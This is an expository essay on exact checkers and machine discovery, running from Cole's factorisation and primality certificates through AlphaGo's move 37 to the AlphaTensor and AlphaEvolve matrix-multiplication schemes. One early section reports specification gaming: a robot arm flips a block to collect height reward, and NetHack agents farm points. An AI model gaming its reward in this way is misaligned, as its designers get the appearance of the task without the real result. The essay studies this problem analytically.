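# Exact checkers and machine discovery: when a surprising answer that passes the check is a real result

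## Exact checks and the argument that a surprise which passes is a discovery

An exact checker is a procedure that accepts a proposed answer to a problem only if the answer meets a written condition. Long multiplication can check a claimed factorisation, the rules of Go can check a claimed win, and proof-checking software can check a claimed theorem. Over the past decade researchers have combined such checkers with machine search, in which a program proposes candidates, often in enormous numbers, and the checker discards the ones that fail. Occasionally a candidate that no expert would have tried passes the check. There is a fairly simple argument that such an answer is a discovery, whereas in much of machine learning a bizarre high-scoring answer is a warning that the scoring has gone wrong. The argument depends on the difference between the work of finding an answer and the work of checking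 it, which mathematicians knew about long before computers.

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which, he claimed, 2^n − 1 is prime. The list included 67. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, finds it obvious that Mersenne had not tested every number on it. In the nineteenth century calculations by the number theorist Édouard Lucas indicated that 2^67 − 1 is composite, a product of smaller numbers, but his method gave no way to find the factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole found them. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, a paper he read to the American Mathematical Society on 31 October 1903, explains how. He worked with quadratic remainders, the remainders that perfect squares leave on division by the number in question. Each known remainder rules out half of the possible factors. Cole sifted the first sixteen million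 natural numbers in this way and found nothing. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2^67 − 1, since x² − y² = (x + y)(x − y) and the two brackets are then the factors. Congruences narrowed x to numbers of the form 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, further sifting left k = 287, and there the search ended:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Checking this takes one long multiplication and no knowledge of quadratic remainders. The mathematician E. T. Bell later told a story in which Cole walked to the board, worked out both sides in chalk without a word and sat down to applause. In Bell's story, Cole afterwards said the search had taken him "three years of Sundays". Corry doubts the story because Bell seems to be the only source for the Sundays and the printed paper contains much more than two sums. But the story is right that the audience could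 have confirmed the result even if every step of Cole's search had been mistaken.

### The basic terms

A *checker* is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer, and a *specification* is the written condition that the answer has to meet. For Cole's problem, the specification might be "two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 2^67 − 1". Without the words "greater than 1", the answer 1 × 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 would pass. A checker is *sound*, or exact, if it never accepts an answer that fails the specification. A sound checker can still reject correct answers, and one that rejects everything is sound but useless. An unsound checker's *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

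A *witness* is a finite object that can be checked to prove that something exists. Cole's pair of numbers is a witness to the claim that 2^67 − 1 has factors. A *certificate* is a record that lets an independent program confirm a claim without repeating the search. Computer scientists who write certifying algorithms, which return evidence along with each output, often use the two words interchangeably. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor. A program returns g as the greatest common divisor of a and b, along with two integers s and t. The checker confirms that g divides both a and b, and that g = s·a + t·b. Any number that divides a and b must also divide s·a + t·b, which is g, so no common divisor is larger than g. For 30 and 12, the program might return 6 with s = 1 and t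 = −2, and the checker would confirm that 6 divides both numbers and that 30 − 24 = 6. Alkassar and colleagues write that how the program arrived at these numbers "is of no concern to the user".

### An exploit and a novel solution

Some strange answers that score well are tricks. *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes a robot arm that had to learn to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking the blocks is difficult, and the arm instead earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face. This is an *exploit*, an answer that scores well through a gap between what the checker tests and what its designers wanted.

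Krakovna and colleagues contrast the flipped block with move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that startled professional players in 2016 and proved pivotal in the game. They argue that the same ingenuity lies behind both, and that it produces a "desirable novel solution" when the specification is right and a flipped block when it is wrong. They place the two on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell them apart. They add that a flipped block is even a good sign for researchers who only want to know how strong a learning algorithm is, since the algorithm has found a new way to do exactly what the reward specified.

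In the block case, the bottom face of the red block really was high off the floor, so a checker that measured its height would have been sound, and right to accept. An exact check doesn't protect against this sort of surprise, because the fault is in the specification the designers wrote. Krakovna and colleagues sketch a fuller specification, which would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily miss one of these conditions. Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a better algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one would never reach, so a specification that worked with a weak search can fail with a strong one.

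Six years later, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) reached much the same view in *AI Finds A Way*, based on 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems. They write that the same optimisation process drives both the breakthroughs and the exploits. They attribute the successes in science to careful problem formulation and strong checks.

### The argument and its premises

The case for taking a strange answer seriously has three premises:

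1. The checker is sound.
2. The specification says what its authors meant.
3. An answer that meets the specification is what they wanted.

Therefore any answer that the checker accepts is a real result, however strange it looks.

The argument's premises do not concern how the answer was found, so the conclusion is the same whether a mathematician, a random generator or a language model proposed it, and whether or not they had good reasons. In *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, Kang and Kim (2026) prove a version of this for a loop in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a deductive program tests each one. If the loop answers "yes", that answer is correct whatever model it uses.

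A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the checker being exact and not merely good. Suppose that a fraction p of the candidates are correct, and that the checker accepts all of these along with a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the false-accept rate f is zero, none of the accepted answers are wrong, however rare correct answers are. If f is one in a thousand and only one candidate in a million is correct, about 99.9 per cent of accepted answers are wrong. People use these methods in long searches for rare objects, where even a small false-accept rate can make most accepted answers wrong. A strange answer is then evidence of error, as it ordinarily is. Even with an exact checker, a very odd answer is a good reason to reread the specification.

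Even a very simple checker can be unsound. LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, includes a program for finding matchings, which are sets of connections in a network no two of which share an endpoint. The program's description and code fill fifteen pages, and its checker fits on one. One of the library's developers used to say that such checkers were simple enough to trust. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove the matching checker correct, they found that it never tested whether the connections in the proposed matching belonged to the network. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), a later account of the same library, points out that an error goes unnoticed only if a program produces a wrong output and the checker also misses it. This is reassuring about ordinary bugs, which have no tendency to produce the particular wrong outputs that the checker misses. It is not reassuring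 about a search that keeps whatever the checker accepts, because such a search does tend to find those outputs.

A person has to check the premise about meaning. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, divides belief in such a proof into two questions. The first is whether the file is a derivation in a given formal system, which a machine can answer. The second is whether the derived formula means what its author claims, for example, that it states Fermat's last theorem. No machine can answer this because one side of the comparison is not formal. Pollack observes that the reader can leave the proof unread and look only at the final statement, its assumptions and the definitions it depends on. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the same case for proofs that AI systems write, and warns that "a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof at all."

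People can also write exactly the specification they intended and still not get what they wanted, because it describes a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they optimise in place of the thing they value. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom level and carry it back to the surface. Success is too rare for a program to learn from, so researchers commonly train on the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over. They earned their points under the game's own scoring, so the specification contained no mistake. The line between a proxy and a badly written specification is not sharp, and the flipped block could count as either.

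A similar problem arises when the check applies to a model of a physical thing. A proof that no program can escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is about a mathematical description of the sandbox. Kang and Kim stress that the proof can be valid while the deployed machine has an opening that the description left out. They see no such risk in a theorem of pure mathematics, because it doesn't describe anything that people deploy.

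### New, and understood

A *discovery* here means a result that is true, wanted and new. The three premises establish only that the result is true and wanted. Inspecting the answer can't show whether it is new, because that depends on what other people already know.

Dharna and colleagues print an account by the physicist Mario Krenn of a program he wrote in 2014, which assembled virtual optics experiments from standard laboratory parts and computed the quantum state each would produce. He wanted photons with complex entanglement, a correlation between particles that has no classical counterpart. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a photon pair with three correlated states, and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later it had found a state with ten. The task did not include Krenn's limit of nine, so the program had broken no rule. After some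 days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, he realised that the program had reinvented a technique from an experiment by Leonard Mandel in the early 1990s, which Krenn had not known about. Nobody had connected the technique to entanglement of this kind before, and Krenn's group went on to generalise it by hand.

Here it took days and an expert to judge whether the result was new. In another case, novelty depended on dates, which had no bearing on how good the result was. Learning agents in a system called M-FOS arrived at extortion strategies for repeated games that theorists had published only about a decade before. Dharna and colleagues remark that in a slightly different timeline, the record would show that a machine found them first.

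People disagree about whether a discovery also needs someone who understands it. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, distinguishes the claims that evidence supports from the stronger claims it does not. For programs and proofs, a passed check supports the claim that the candidate satisfies the stated constraints, but it does not explain the mechanism. Pollack holds that explanation has no bearing on whether a formal proof is correct, but that it helps the reader see that the formal theorem means what its author claims. So a result that nobody can explain may be true and still be harder to judge, because readers have one less way to catch a wrong specification.

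### Claims that something exists and claims that nothing does

Cole's multiplication settles the matter because the claim is that factors exist. Kang and Kim state the general point in logical notation. Let R(a, w) be a check that a program can always finish, where a is the problem and w a candidate answer. One passing w proves the existence claim "some w passes", but no single w can prove "every w fails", because that claim covers all candidates.

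A failed search does not settle the question either, unless the searcher knows that the list of candidates was complete. After sifting sixteen million numbers, Cole knew only that 2^67 − 1 had no factor in that range, and its smaller factor turned out to be about twelve times the last number he had sifted. For some problems, no improvement in the search removes this difficulty. No program can decide, for every mathematical sentence, whether it has a proof. Kang and Kim show that a loop combining a proof checker with any computable proposer and any stopping rule will wrongly answer "no" on infinitely many sentences that have proofs. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could put those exceptions in a table, and the loop and the table together would decide every case, which is impossible. A better proposer finds more proofs within a given budget, but its failure to find one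 never proves that none exists.

Claims of non-existence therefore need a proof, and sometimes the proof is short. If a network is connected, the witness is a tree of connections that reaches every point. If it is not, the witness is a group of points with no connection to the rest, which a checker can confirm by looking at each connection once. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* describes the same arrangement for whether a network can be drawn in the plane with no two lines crossing. If it can, the program returns a drawing in combinatorial form, and if it can't, the program returns a forbidden pattern that the network contains. The second case relies on a theorem that a network containing the pattern has no such drawing. Once that theorem has been proved, showing the pattern is enough to prove that a particular network has no such drawing.

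Prime numbers show how much an exact check can depend on finding the right theorem. Trial division can show that a number is prime, but a second person has to repeat all of it to confirm the result, as PrimePages' *certificate of primality* notes. If the number is composite, the divisor found is enough to prove it. *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate* (Pratt, 1975) proved that every prime has a short certificate that it is prime. Pratt's certificates build on a test by Lucas, under which a number n is prime if there is some a for which a^(n−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by n, while a^((n−1)/q) does not, for any prime q that divides n − 1. The certificate consists of a, the primes q, and a certificate for each q in turn.

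That last part is easy to leave out, but without it the checker is unsound. For example, a checker that doesn't test whether the listed factors are prime would accept 85 as prime, given a = 4 and the claim that the prime factors of 84 are 6 and 14. The product is right, 4^84 leaves remainder 1 on division by 85, and 4^14 and 4^6 both leave 16, so every other test passes. But 85 is 5 × 17, and neither 6 nor 14 is prime. For larger claims of non-existence, such as those from a SAT solver (a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula), the certificate is a proof log that can be enormous.

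Someone who has to judge a strange answer can take the questions in this order:

1. Does the claim say that something exists or that nothing does, and what witness or certificate comes with it?
2. Does the check cover the whole specification, or only some test cases, a simulation, or the score of a learned judge (a trained model that rates answers)?
3. Can the checker accept an answer that fails the specification?
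4. Does the specification say what its authors meant?
5. Is meeting it what they wanted, or does it describe a proxy?
6. Is the result new?
7. Can anyone explain it, and does the intended use need an explanation?

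## Checking a game: AlphaGo's move 37

Krakovna and colleagues gave move 37 as their example of a surprise that was right. It came in the second of five games that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional of the highest rank, 9 dan, with 18 world titles. The rules of Go are an exact checker of who won a game, and AlphaGo won this one. Judging whether move 37 was a good move requires other evidence.

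### The fifth-line shoulder hit

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass. Under the Chinese rules, which applied in Seoul, each side counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they enclose. Black moves first, so White receives 7.5 extra points, and the half point rules out a draw.

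The edge of the board helps to enclose territory, so players care a great deal about a stone's distance from it. Each stone in a row along the third line has two empty points between it and the edge, and on the fourth line it has three. Go teachers traditionally treated the third line as the place to take territory and the fourth as the place to build strength facing the centre.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. Usually the enemy stone is on the third line and the shoulder hit on the fourth. The defender pushes along the third line and gets a thin strip of territory, while the attacker gets a wall facing the centre. In game 2, Lee played move 36 on the fourth line at the right-hand side, and AlphaGo, playing Black, made a shoulder hit against it on the fifth line with move 37. By the usual reckoning that was a line too high,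 because White could push along the fourth line and collect three points a stone instead of two.

Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating in English, placed the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it elsewhere because he thought the move had been relayed wrongly. Lee spent nearly fifteen minutes of his two hours on his reply. Redmond later called the move "creative" and "unique". An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's counter "exquisite". Lee resigned after 211 moves. He told the press that he was speechless and had never felt he was leading, according to the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016). After the match, Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000.

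### What AlphaGo estimates and what it can check

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version played Lee. AlphaGo's search uses two kinds of neural network.

The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict human moves, using 29.4 million positions from the games of strong players on an online server. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human's move 57 per cent of the time. DeepMind then trained a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win by any margin, −1 for a loss and nothing at any step before the end. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80 per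 cent of games.

The *value network* takes a position and returns one number, a forecast of who will win. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Silver and colleagues express what the number stands for as a chain of approximations:

v_θ(s) ≈ v^p(s) ≈ v*(s).

v*(s) is the result from position s if both sides play perfectly, v^p(s) is the average result if the self-play network p plays both sides, and v_θ(s) is the value network's output. Researchers can measure the gap between v_θ(s) and v^p(s) by playing out more games, but they cannot measure the gap between v^p(s) and v*(s) because nobody knows what perfect play is on a full-sized board.

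The search follows many imagined continuations from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average evaluation of the continuations that went through that move, and u is a bonus for moves that the search has so far neglected:

u = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move).

P is the move's probability according to the policy network that learned from humans, and c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The bonus lets the search reach moves that hardly any human would play. If P is 1 in 10,000 and the search has run a million continuations without trying the move, the bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.5, which is large on a scale from −1 to +1. (This leaves out a rescaling of P in the published program.) If the move evaluates well, its Q rises and the search returns to it. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most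 visits.

Google's 1 in 10,000 figure probably comes from this same network, though the company attributes it only to "our data". If so, it is the network's estimate of how likely a strong online player was to make the move, rather than a frequency counted from games. It measures how surprising the move was, not how good it was.

When AlphaGo's search reaches a new position, it evaluates that position in two ways. It takes the value network's output, and it also uses a fast, crude policy to play the game to the end and scores the final board. The published program weighted the two results equally. Scoring a finished board is the only exact part of the system. But the crude policy matched human moves only 24.2 per cent of the time, so the exact score of its weakly played game is still an estimate for the real game.

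In self-play training the program played each game to the end and scored it, but game 2 in Seoul ended when Lee resigned. *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (British Go Association, 2016) explains that he resigned because Black was a few points ahead. The rules count a resignation as a loss, so the result stands, but it reflects Lee's own count of the board rather than a final score. Programs may resign on weaker grounds. The published AlphaGo resigned when its search estimated its chance of winning at below 10 per cent. Anyone who scores a search by game results should play a sample of the resigned games to the end, since a player who resigns a winning position turns a win into a loss.

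### What the win proves

The record of game 2 shows that Black could beat this opponent on this occasion. The strangeness of move 37 doesn't weaken that evidence, so the argument for taking surprises seriously holds this far. The claim that move 37 was sound is much stronger. Since draws are impossible, every position is a win for one side or the other under perfect play. Move 37 was sound only if Black had a winning answer to every White reply, and to every reply after that, until the end of the game. Silver and colleagues estimate that a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 possible sequences, and game 2 followed only one of them.

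A player can also win despite making bad moves, if the opponent makes worse ones. AlphaGo's win can't show that move 37 caused it, because that would require a comparison with what would have happened if AlphaGo had played elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues call the move "pivotal", and DeepMind still credits it with having "helped AlphaGo win the game".

Move 37 was probably good, but it probably did not turn the game. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later open-source program much stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo, would have made another exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer says that the engine's evaluation hardly changes over move 37 and the next few moves, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had alternatives of about equal value. He also says that a recent KataGo network gives the move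 a probability of about a quarter before any search.

Engine analysis can't rule out that the move affected Lee himself. He spent about an eighth of his main time on his reply, and according to the British Go Association, he was in his last overtime period by the end, while AlphaGo was in its first.

### Lee's move 78

AlphaGo had Black again in game 4 and held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Lee then played move 78, a wedge (a stone placed between two of the opponent's). AlphaGo answered with a mistake and resigned after move 180. Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win.

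When AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. The estimate stayed high until move 87, when it collapsed. The loss alone is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong, because a 70 per cent forecast should fail three times in ten. The sudden collapse is better evidence, because if the mistake was at move 79, the position had changed eight moves before the estimate did. The rules of Go could not check the estimate during play, because they determine the winner only at the end of the game.

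AlphaGo may have missed the wedge for the same reason that move 37 startled commentators, which is that the move seemed so unlikely. Google gives move 78 the same 1 in 10,000 chance as move 37. A contributor to the forum thread *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls an interview in which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, put AlphaGo's own figure even lower. With P that small, the search would have explored the wedge very little before Lee played it.

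The wedge may not have been sound. Another member of the forum, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked whether it would have worked if Black had replied one point to the side. He suspected that White could then do no better than a ko, a fight in which the players keep recapturing the same point, and that White would probably lose it. If he was right, Lee's most famous move won the game only because AlphaGo missed the best defence. Even so, the case that the wedge caused the win is far stronger than the case for move 37, because AlphaGo answered the wedge with a mistake and the estimate then collapsed.

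### How to judge a single move

One way to test move 37 is to have two players start from the position before it many times. They play n games with the move and n games with the best alternative, and the winning rates are compared. When both rates are near one half, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n), so detecting a difference of two percentage points at two standard errors takes about 5,000 games with each move. The players also need to choose moves with some randomness, or they will repeat the same game. This test estimates v^p, the value of the move for these players. The estimate may be far from v*, because both players may miss a refutation.

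A few games are weak evidence even of a whole program's strength. If AlphaGo and Lee had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have won at least four games out of five about 19 per cent of the time. Better evidence came around New Year 2017, when an improved version won all 60 of its fast online games. Playing conditions also matter. Fan Hui lost all five of his formal games in October 2015, but he won two of the five faster, informal games he played on the same days.

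A stronger engine is quicker and usually the best judge available, but its evaluation is also a learned estimate. In the forum thread *How is your positional judgement?*, the engine ELF gave Black a 96½ per cent chance of winning in a game where KataGo gave 68 per cent and a lead of 7.8 points. Both engines had Black ahead, and much of the difference probably reflects different estimates of how reliably a player would convert the lead, which depends on the player. Comparing two moves within one engine is therefore safer than comparing percentages across engines, and a lead in points is easier to interpret than either.

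Modern engines are also weaker in large fights and unusual shapes, according to Jane Street, a trading firm that has published an account of training KataGo on a very hard Go problem. Strange moves often lead to such positions. In a game on the site *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent by move 9, but it lost to a program trained specifically to beat it. Move 37 is a fairly safe case for an engine, because its developer thinks the continuations are simple and the difficulty lies in weighing the resulting positions, which engines do very well. Move 78 began a sharp fight, where their judgement is less reliable.

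The best humans are also closer in strength to engines than people often assume. In 2026, according to the game designer Frank Lantz, the Korean grandmaster Shin Jinseo beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. The result suggests that a leading professional's objection to an engine's evaluation is worth considering. It doesn't prove that KataGo made mistakes, since the handicap may be enough for a perfect player to win.

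Only an exact solution would settle the matter, and Go has them for some positions. Late in the game the board often splits into separate regions, and an exact solver can work out perfect play, much as complete tables give it for chess positions with few pieces. Researchers have graded KataGo's moves with such a solver and found that the engine struggled to match it. Smaller boards are also easier to check. KataGo Books, a project that extends engine analysis of 7 × 7 Go position by position, reports several errors in KataGo's live judgement that were found as the analysis grew. At move 37 of game 2, more than 300 points were still empty. Nobody has an exact solution for a position of that size, so the best verdict on the move is still an estimate.

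## Checking an identity: matrix multiplication with fewer steps

Nobody can check a Go move against every possible reply. For some problems, though, a short calculation covers every case, and matrix multiplication is one of them. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. The entry in row i and column j of the product C = AB is the sum of each number in row i of A times the matching number in column j of B. For two 2 × 2 matrices this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen showed that seven are enough:

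- p1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- p2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- p3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- p4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- p5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- p6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- p7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of the product are then

- c11 = p1 + p4 − p5 + p7
- c12 = p3 + p5
- c21 = p2 + p4
- c22 = p1 − p2 + p3 + p6.

The second line is easy to confirm. Expanding p3 + p5 gives a11b12 − a11b22 + a11b22 + a12b22. The middle terms cancel, leaving a11b12 + a12b22, which is the right answer.

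Strassen's scheme is not worthwhile for one pair of 2 × 2 matrices, because it saves only one multiplication and needs 18 additions and subtractions where the ordinary method needs 4. It is useful for larger matrices. A 4 × 4 matrix can be cut into four 2 × 2 blocks, and Strassen's formulas still hold when the letters stand for blocks instead of numbers. The seven block products take seven multiplications each, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, applying the same step ten times reduces the count from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about 282 million. In general, an n × n product takes n^(log2 7) multiplications, or about n^2.807, instead of n³. The additions change the constant in front but not the exponent. Any scheme that multiplies k × k matrices with R products gives the exponent log_k R in the same way.

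The formulas still hold when the entries are blocks instead of numbers, because every product has entries of A on the left and entries of B on the right. The order matters because XY and YX usually differ for blocks.

### Correctness as a finite list of equalities

Every scheme of this kind amounts to a set of coefficients. For each product r, a list u gives the amount of each entry of A in the left-hand factor, a list v does the same for B, and a list w gives the amount of the product that goes into each entry of C. The target is a three-dimensional array T, with one cell for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. The cell holds 1 if that entry of A times that entry of B belongs in that entry of C, and 0 if it doesn't. The scheme is correct if and only if, for every cell (i, j, k),

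u_i v_j w_k, summed over all the products r, equals T_ijk.

These are the Brent equations, which *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) states for matrices of any shape. Mathematicians call a solution with R products a rank-R decomposition of the array.

For 2 × 2 matrices the array has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, eight of which hold a 1. The cell for a11, b22 and c12 should hold 0, because a11b22 is not a term of c12. In Strassen's scheme p3 contributes 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 to that cell, p5 contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and the other products contribute nothing. If all 64 cells are correct, the scheme is correct for every pair of 2 × 2 matrices, and for blocks of any size. For 4 × 4 matrices the array has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 cells. Checking a scheme with 48 products takes fewer than 400,000 multiplications, which a computer does in well under a second.

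Finding a solution is far harder than checking one. For 3 × 3 matrices and 23 products, *New ways to multiply 3 x 3-matrices* (2019) counts 729 cubic equations in 621 unknowns. For 4 × 4 matrices and 48 products, there are 2,304 unknowns.

Clerical mistakes can occur in the equalities. Some authors use the transpose of C, which swaps its rows and columns, because the equations then look more symmetric. A checker built on one convention will reject a correct scheme written in the other. *Symmetries of matrix multiplication algorithms. I* (2015) recommends repeating the check after each change of notation to catch such mistakes.

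### AlphaTensor's game

Because the check takes so little compute, a program can run it at the end of every attempt. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search into a single-player game. Their program, AlphaTensor, is based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, which learned Go, chess and shogi purely from self-play.

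1. The state of the game is an array of numbers. At the start it is the target T.
2. A move is a choice of three lists u, v and w, in other words one product of the scheme. The program subtracts u_i v_j w_k from each cell of the array.
3. Each move costs one point.
4. The game ends when every cell is zero. The subtracted terms then add up to T, so the moves are a correct scheme, and their number is its number of products.
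5. If the player reaches a fixed limit of moves first, it pays a further penalty, an upper bound on the number of products that the remaining array would need.

AlphaTensor picks its coefficients from a small set such as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so there is no rounding and a result of zero is exactly zero. As in AlphaGo, a neural network suggests moves and predicts the final score, and a tree search uses both. A win at Go may be due to the opponent's mistakes, but a finished game in AlphaTensor has no opponent and proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices.

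The game is still hard to play because, for most sizes of interest, a player has more than 10^12 possible moves at each step, compared with hundreds in Go. Fawzi and colleagues made up for this with extra training data. At the start of each game they applied a random change of basis, which rewrites the matrices in different coordinates and gives a different-looking array that needs the same number of products. AlphaTensor played in the new coordinates, and a program translated the solution back. They also generated solved examples by adding up random terms to make an array, which is much easier than splitting a given array into few terms. Training on a mixture of these examples and real games worked much better than training on either alone.

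A single trained network handled all the shapes up to 5 × 5. It rediscovered Strassen's scheme and cut the number of products used to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76. For 4 × 4 matrices, it found more than 14,000 schemes with 49 products, none equivalent to another or to Strassen's scheme applied twice, which was the only such scheme mathematicians knew before.

Its best-known result is a scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Fawzi and colleagues called it the first improvement on Strassen's 49, to their knowledge, in fifty years. The number system is part of the specification, and working modulo 2 makes the specification easier to meet, because each of the 4,096 sums only has to be odd where T holds a 1 and even where it holds a 0. Over the ordinary numbers, a sum of 3 in place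 of 1 is an error. The scheme works wherever 1 + 1 = 0, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* confirms that it works nowhere else.

### AlphaEvolve's scheme with 48 products

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers of the form x + yi, where i² = −1) with 48 products. It came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model rewrites programs and an automatic scorer keeps the better ones. Over 15 changes, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for schemes by gradient descent, adjusting the coefficients a little at a time to reduce the error, and that program found the scheme. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve's programs matched the best known count for 38 of the 54 shapes it tried and beat it for 14, so they fell short on two.

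This kind of search needs more care at the end than AlphaTensor's game because gradient descent yields decimals, and a tiny error in every cell does not show that an exact solution is close by. Some arrays have approximate decompositions with arbitrarily small error but no exact decomposition with the same number of terms. Someone therefore has to replace the decimals with exact values and check the equalities again. AlphaEvolve's scheme, whose coefficients are simple fractions and multiples of i, passes this test.

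The best independent evidence came a month later from Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They found that a group of 32 symmetries generates all 48 products from two, 16 from one and 32 from the other. They then found a change of basis that removes i from those two products and from the four symmetries that generate the group, and printed the resulting 48 products in full, with ordinary fractions as coefficients. A change of basis can be undone, so checking the rational scheme also confirms the complex one.

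Their version also answered an objection. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had pointed out earlier that month that AlphaEvolve's scheme multiplies complex numbers even when both matrices are real. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, counted three real multiplications for each complex one, so the true cost for real matrices lay somewhere between 50 and 144. With rational coefficients it is 48. (Whether fewer multiplications make a faster program is a separate question.)

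The rational scheme divides by 8, so it needs a number system in which 2 has an inverse. Dumas and colleagues describe it in their abstract as valid over any ring "except those of characteristic 2", meaning those where 1 + 1 = 0. That is slightly too broad, because in arithmetic modulo 4, 1 + 1 is not 0 but 2 still has no inverse, so the scheme's divisions are undefined. Moran and colleagues later proved that no change of basis turns AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with whole-number coefficients.

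### Who had 48 first

Google DeepMind described the new scheme as an improvement on Strassen's algorithm, "previously known as the best in this setting". Whether that claim is true depends on what the setting is, not on the 4,096 equalities.

If the entries are just complex numbers, 48 products were enough long before 2025. The American mathematician Shmuel Winograd had found a trick that relies on xy and yx being equal:

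(a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) = a1b1 + a2b2 + a1a2 + b1b2.

One multiplication gives two of the wanted terms plus two unwanted ones. Each unwanted term involves only a row of A or only a column of B, so a program can calculate it once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, the 16 entries take two multiplications each, the rows take 8 more and the columns another 8, for a total of 48. According to the MaplePrimes forum post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, Abraham Waksman reached 46 in 1970 with a method that needs division by 2, and Andreas Rosowski later removed the division. All of these schemes mix entries of A and B inside one factor, so they fail on blocks and don't improve the exponent. They are correct for numbers, but a checker based on the Brent equations can't represent them. Calling a scheme the first below 49 is therefore accurate only if the claim is limited to schemes that work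 on blocks.

Even with that condition, AlphaEvolve was not the first. The Russian mathematician Igor Kaporin submitted a 48-product scheme over the complex numbers to a Moscow journal in March 2024, fourteen months before DeepMind's announcement. *Finding complex-valued solutions of Brent equations using nonlinear least squares* (Kaporin, 2024) uses symmetries to reduce the number of unknowns and then solves the remaining equations numerically. *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*, which he submitted a day later, reports the same count. Dumas and colleagues mention his result in a footnote. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* and Epoch AI's problem page still credit AlphaEvolve with the first such scheme.

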